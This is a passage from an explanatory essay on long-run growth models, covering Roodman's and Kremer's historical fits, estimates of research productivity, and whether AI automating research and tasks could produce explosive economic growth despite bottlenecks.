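- Doubling every input except technology doubles output, so a fixed supply of land does not hold growth back. If land's share is a third, as Kremer assumes, the same B gives φ_A of about 0.36.
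- Technology makes all inputs more productive together, and on average it does not change how much people and capital grow for each unit of output invested in them.
- Growth is so fast that deaths and worn-out capital hardly matter.

The last assumption fails for most of the record. In Roodman's illustration of the model, people die at 2% a year and capital wears out at 3%, but premodern output grew by less than 0.1% a year on average. Kremer's Malthusian equation suits those centuries better and gives a very different φ. With Roodman's B of 0.56 for population, land's share at a third and ψ = 1, φ is about −0.3, well inside Jones's range. Romer's φ = 1 would require ψ to be 0.56. The same history can therefore support either model, depending on how the other inputs respond to output.

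Modern data on research spending give a much lower φ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared US research effort with productivity growth. Their data for 1930 to 2015 imply a φ of −2.1. Roodman recalculated the figure with research spending as the input and got a φ_A of about −3, so spending had to grow four times as fast as technology to keep technology growing steadily. Philippon's finding also suggests a low φ, because if TFP rises by the same amount each year while research effort grows, φ must be below 0.

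Even φ_A = −3 would give a B of 0.2 if output fed back into every input, so long-run acceleration is compatible with ideas becoming much harder to find. Roodman suggests that research may have become harder over the past 50 years without any clear trend over the longer record. But Bloom and colleagues measured research effort separately from technology, which no one can do for 10,000 BC or even 1800. Their estimate is much better evidence for the value of φ in modern research than a figure inferred from 12,000 years of world output.

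## What the historical fits imply for forecasts of growth with AI

Roodman's median explosion date of 2047 depends on extra output leading to extra people, as it did for most of history. But that no longer happens. Roodman notes that world fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20, even as people got richer. This is the strongest objection to using either historical fit as a forecast, and Kremer's own theory already included falling fertility at higher incomes.

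### How rising incomes broke the feedback

In Kremer's simple model, population jumps to whatever level technology can support. In his fuller model, it grows at a limited rate that depends on income per person. This rate rises with income up to a level Kremer calls y*, then falls as income rises further. Among the reasons he gives for the fall are that people stay in education longer and that higher wages increase the income people, especially women, give up when they spend time raising children.

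Under these assumptions, population growth eventually stops accelerating. For income per person to stay constant, population has to grow about three times as fast as technology (if α is 2/3). As technology grows faster, population must too, but in the model population grows faster only when income is higher. Income therefore rises gradually. Once it passes y*, further increases slow population growth, and better technology mostly makes people richer.

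Technology may keep accelerating for a while after that, because population is still growing or grew quickly in the past. Once population levels off, technology's growth rate stays constant in Romer's case and declines in Jones's. Kremer says he designed his model for historical conditions, not current ones.

When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, his test found little evidence of a change in 1970. He believed in the change anyway, because earlier shortfalls in population growth had come from wars, epidemics and tyranny, while the recent one came from rising income. Roodman's curve could likewise fit 12,000 years of data well even if the mechanism behind it had stopped working.

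Roodman gives a partial answer with a larger model that has separate equations for population and education. In this model, better technology leads parents to have fewer children and invest more in each. Growth still explodes because better education makes up for having fewer children. But fertility has been falling for decades and world output has not accelerated, so education does not seem to have made up for it in practice.

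The richest economies have not accelerated much either. US income per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory and the demographic transition explain both this steady growth and the long acceleration before it. Roodman is less sure, because if population growth sustains income growth, as Jones proposes, US income growth should have slowed when US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

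Davidson answers that the number of researchers matters, and that it has grown roughly exponentially. This number can grow faster than the population if a rising share of people go into research. That share cannot rise forever, so Jones's model predicts that growth will gradually slow if the population is stable.

### Roodman's forecast against growth since 2019

The hyperbolic equation without shocks or depreciation gives a growth rate of 1 / (0.552 × (2047 − t)) in year t, using Roodman's preferred B of 0.552 and an explosion in 2047. The table compares this rate with actual growth.

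| Year | Growth on the hyperbolic path (%) | Actual growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 7.9 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| 2026 | 8.6 | 3.1 (forecast) |

The 2019 figure comes from Roodman's data, and the others come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) gives the 2024 figure. Hou Xintong (2026), in the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports the 2025 figure from the 2026 edition, and ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports the 2026 forecast.

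On the hyperbolic path, GWP would have risen by 68% between 2019 and 2026, compared with 27% under seven years of 3.5% growth. The shortfall dates back to the 1960s and is widening, which makes it stronger evidence against the model than a single slow year would be, given the large shocks in Roodman's model.

AI has not yet closed the feedback loop. According to Hou, the IMF thinks that AI investment is supporting demand in 2026, while conflict in the Middle East is holding growth back. The IMF thinks it is not yet clear whether AI will also raise productivity growth.

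Roodman's fit gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043, but it starts from too high a growth rate. When Davidson made the model start from actual world growth of about 3.5% in 2020, the date moved to about 2075. Starting from 2%, which is closer to growth in the richest economies, moved it to 2110 or later. The delay is long because growth has to double more times to reach 30%, and in a hyperbolic model the first doublings take longest.

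### How AI could restore the feedback

In the past, higher output supported more people, some of whom had new ideas. If AI could do the work of researchers, higher output could again lead to more research, by paying for more computers and electricity. Davidson argues that this could bring back accelerating growth, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a large rise in output.

The argument does not require Romer's φ = 1. Suppose machines do all the work, in research as well as in production. Output is then A · K, where K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI researchers. If society spends a fixed share of output, s, on more machines, and K replaces people in the idea production function, then

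dK/dt = s · A · K

dA/dt = g · K^ψ · A^φ

The first equation makes the growth rate of K equal to s · A, so better technology makes the stock of machines grow faster. To find where this leads, suppose A rises in proportion to 1/(T−t). Its growth rate is then 1/(T−t). The second equation makes the same growth rate equal to g · K^ψ / A^(1−φ), so K^ψ has to rise in proportion to A^(1−φ) / (T−t), which is proportional to (T−t)^(−(2−φ)). The solution is therefore

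A proportional to 1/(T−t)

K proportional to (T−t)^(−(2−φ)/ψ)

This path also satisfies the first equation, because K's growth rate and A are both proportional to 1/(T−t). K and A both reach infinity at date T for any φ below 1 and any ψ above 0. A low φ means each improvement takes more machines than the last, but the economy supplies machines at an ever-increasing rate. This cannot happen in Jones's original model, because researchers are people and their numbers do not respond to output.

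The value of φ still affects the timing. Output's scale exponent in this example is B = ψ / (ψ + 2 − φ). The table is for ψ = 1 and an economy on the path above that is growing by 3% a year.

| φ | Where the value comes from | B | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Romer's case | 0.50 | 67 |
| 0.5 | Jones's long-run simulation | 0.40 | 83 |
| −2.1 | Bloom and colleagues' estimate for US research | 0.20 | 170 |

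These times are measured from the point when machines can do everything, so they are not forecasts. They show that even with the most pessimistic estimate of φ, growth still explodes, but more slowly.

### Fixed resources and fixed computers

Roodman reaches a similar result in his larger model, where capital, population and education all respond to output but natural resources are fixed. He asks whether output could stay constant. If constant output is unstable, a small rise in output leads to further growth and a small fall leads to further decline.

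Let r be the share of natural resources in production. When technology has no effect, on average, on how much the other inputs grow for each unit of output invested in them, Roodman's condition for instability becomes

φ_A + (1−r)(1−φ_A) > 0

where φ_A, as before, measures how the results of a given research budget change as technology improves. Rearranging gives φ_A > −(1−r)/r. Roodman sets r at 0.1, so constant output is unstable whenever φ_A is above −9. His recalculation of Bloom and colleagues' estimate, about −3, passes easily.

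The result depends heavily on the resource share r. If r were one third, as Kremer assumes for land, φ_A would have to be above −2, so −3 would be too low. A φ_A of −3 is high enough only if r is below one quarter. A share of one quarter or more seems unlikely for a modern economy, but AI could raise r that far if energy or minerals became the main limit on growth.

Instability can also lead to decay instead of an explosion. Roodman ran his model twice, with starting values for technology, capital and education that differed by only 0.3%. The economy with the higher values exploded around 1800, and the other decayed because depreciation outpaced investment.

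AI improving its own software would be a faster route, because it doesn't require new computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If computing power is fixed and A stands for efficiency, AI labour is proportional to A, and A^ψ · A^φ replaces K^ψ · A^φ. Growth is then hyperbolic only if ψ + φ is above 1. With ψ = 1, Jones's φ of 0.5 meets this condition, but Bloom and colleagues' φ of −2.1 does not. However, φ for AI software may differ from φ for the whole economy.

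*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth because they let the same computers run more AI researchers. Without these gains, the number of AI researchers is fixed, and Jones's model cannot sustain exponential growth.

Software research also needs computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the outcome depends on how well extra research labour can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes easily, the condition for an explosion is again ψ + φ > 1. If it substitutes poorly, an explosion requires φ > 1, which rules one out in both Romer's and Jones's cases. A φ above 1 would also let a constant number of human researchers produce an explosion without AI.

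### Tasks that machines cannot do

Both of these loops assume that AI takes over every essential task. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, of the growth model), who reviewed Davidson's report, doubts that it will. In his view, the tasks that improve slowly determine how fast the economy grows. Agriculture once made up about half of US output, but it became so productive that food got cheap and its share fell to a couple of percent. The computing power a dollar buys has also grown by more than 30% a year without speeding up overall economic growth.

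How much a bottleneck matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, more of one task makes up poorly for a lack of another. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at a share m of tasks, and output of the rest stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1−m)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Benjamin Jones calculated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income per person by only 50%. Davidson used a σ of 2/3, which he considers standard, and got a fourfold increase. In the formula above, the 50% figure corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. The difference between the two income estimates grows as AI takes over more tasks.

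| Share of tasks automated | Increase in output with σ = 2/3 | Increase in output with σ ≈ 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 90% | 100-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 15-fold |

Even the fourfold increase would allow only about five years of growth at 30% a year. Longer explosive growth requires AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks, or people to get much better at them. Davidson thinks AI could sustain such growth by inventing robots for physical work or new products that people value highly, such as treatments that greatly extend life. He also suggests that output used by AIs and robots could grow at 30% for longer than output that people consume.

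Recent models differ on whether automation can advance fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two of them. In a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate both goods and research, but slowly improving labour holds growth back. In a 2026 model by Davidson and others, growth can still become infinite if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also finds that growth can become infinite, when data and capital accumulate together and keep extending the range of tasks that machines can do. The models differ largely over how fast automation will advance, and the historical fits contain no evidence about that.

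Some delays would remain even if AI could do every task. Benjamin Jones points out that new theories need testing, and if a test required a larger particle collider, scientists would have to wait for it to be built. More self-driving cars would not make journeys faster, and could slow them by adding to traffic. Workers and owners who stood to lose from AI might also block its use. Davidson replies that if one region allowed full automation, it would grow so fast that other regions would have to follow or become a small part of the world economy. This is a good answer to local resistance, but it does not address slow experiments or construction.

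Roodman points out that his equations leave out physical limits. They treat investment and invention as instantaneous, which may be harmless when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour, and they ignore the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior. In one simulation, he let natural resources renew themselves slowly while production used them up. The economy still accelerated, but as it neared an explosion, its resources collapsed and output fell to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people would react to the shortage, but the result shows that an accelerating economy need not keep growing.

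### Using the fits as a forecast or a precedent

Roodman uses the fit to challenge the common expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and does not treat 2047 as a literal forecast. He concludes that the economy is less stable than this expectation implies and could grow enormously or collapse. Hanson comes closer to a forecast, because he extrapolates from past jumps to the next one.

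Davidson gives Roodman's fit little weight in predicting when advanced AI will arrive. The fit assumes that output already feeds back into the number of researchers, so it cannot predict when AI will restore that feedback. By default, he trusts models like Jones's instead. If AI did restore the feedback, he would trust Roodman's projections more.

Even then, the fitted B would be a poor guide to the speed of growth, because it describes a feedback loop that depended on births, farming and the slow spread of ideas. People take many years to grow up and learn a skill, while developers can copy a trained AI as soon as they have the computers to run it. The speed would also depend on the cost of running an AI researcher and people's willingness to hand over decisions, which the historical data don't measure.

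Davidson uses history as a reason not to dismiss explosive growth. Growth has already risen tenfold, from about 0.3% to 3% a year, so he thinks another tenfold rise, to 30%, deserves serious consideration. Benjamin Jones accepts that growth accelerated, whether smoothly or in a single step, but rejects this argument because the ratio depends on how slow early growth was. If early growth was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. He considers it safer to say that growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, which is not a precedent for the 27-point rise needed to reach 30%.

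Davidson replies that in 1600 this argument would have counted against 3% growth, which later happened. To avoid extreme ratios, he would count only growth rates that lasted several doublings of the economy. His reply shows that the lack of precedent is weak evidence against 30% growth, but it does not make such growth likely. Benjamin Jones still considers sustained 30% growth very unlikely, mainly because of bottlenecks. He finds a limited period of it, such as a decade, more plausible.
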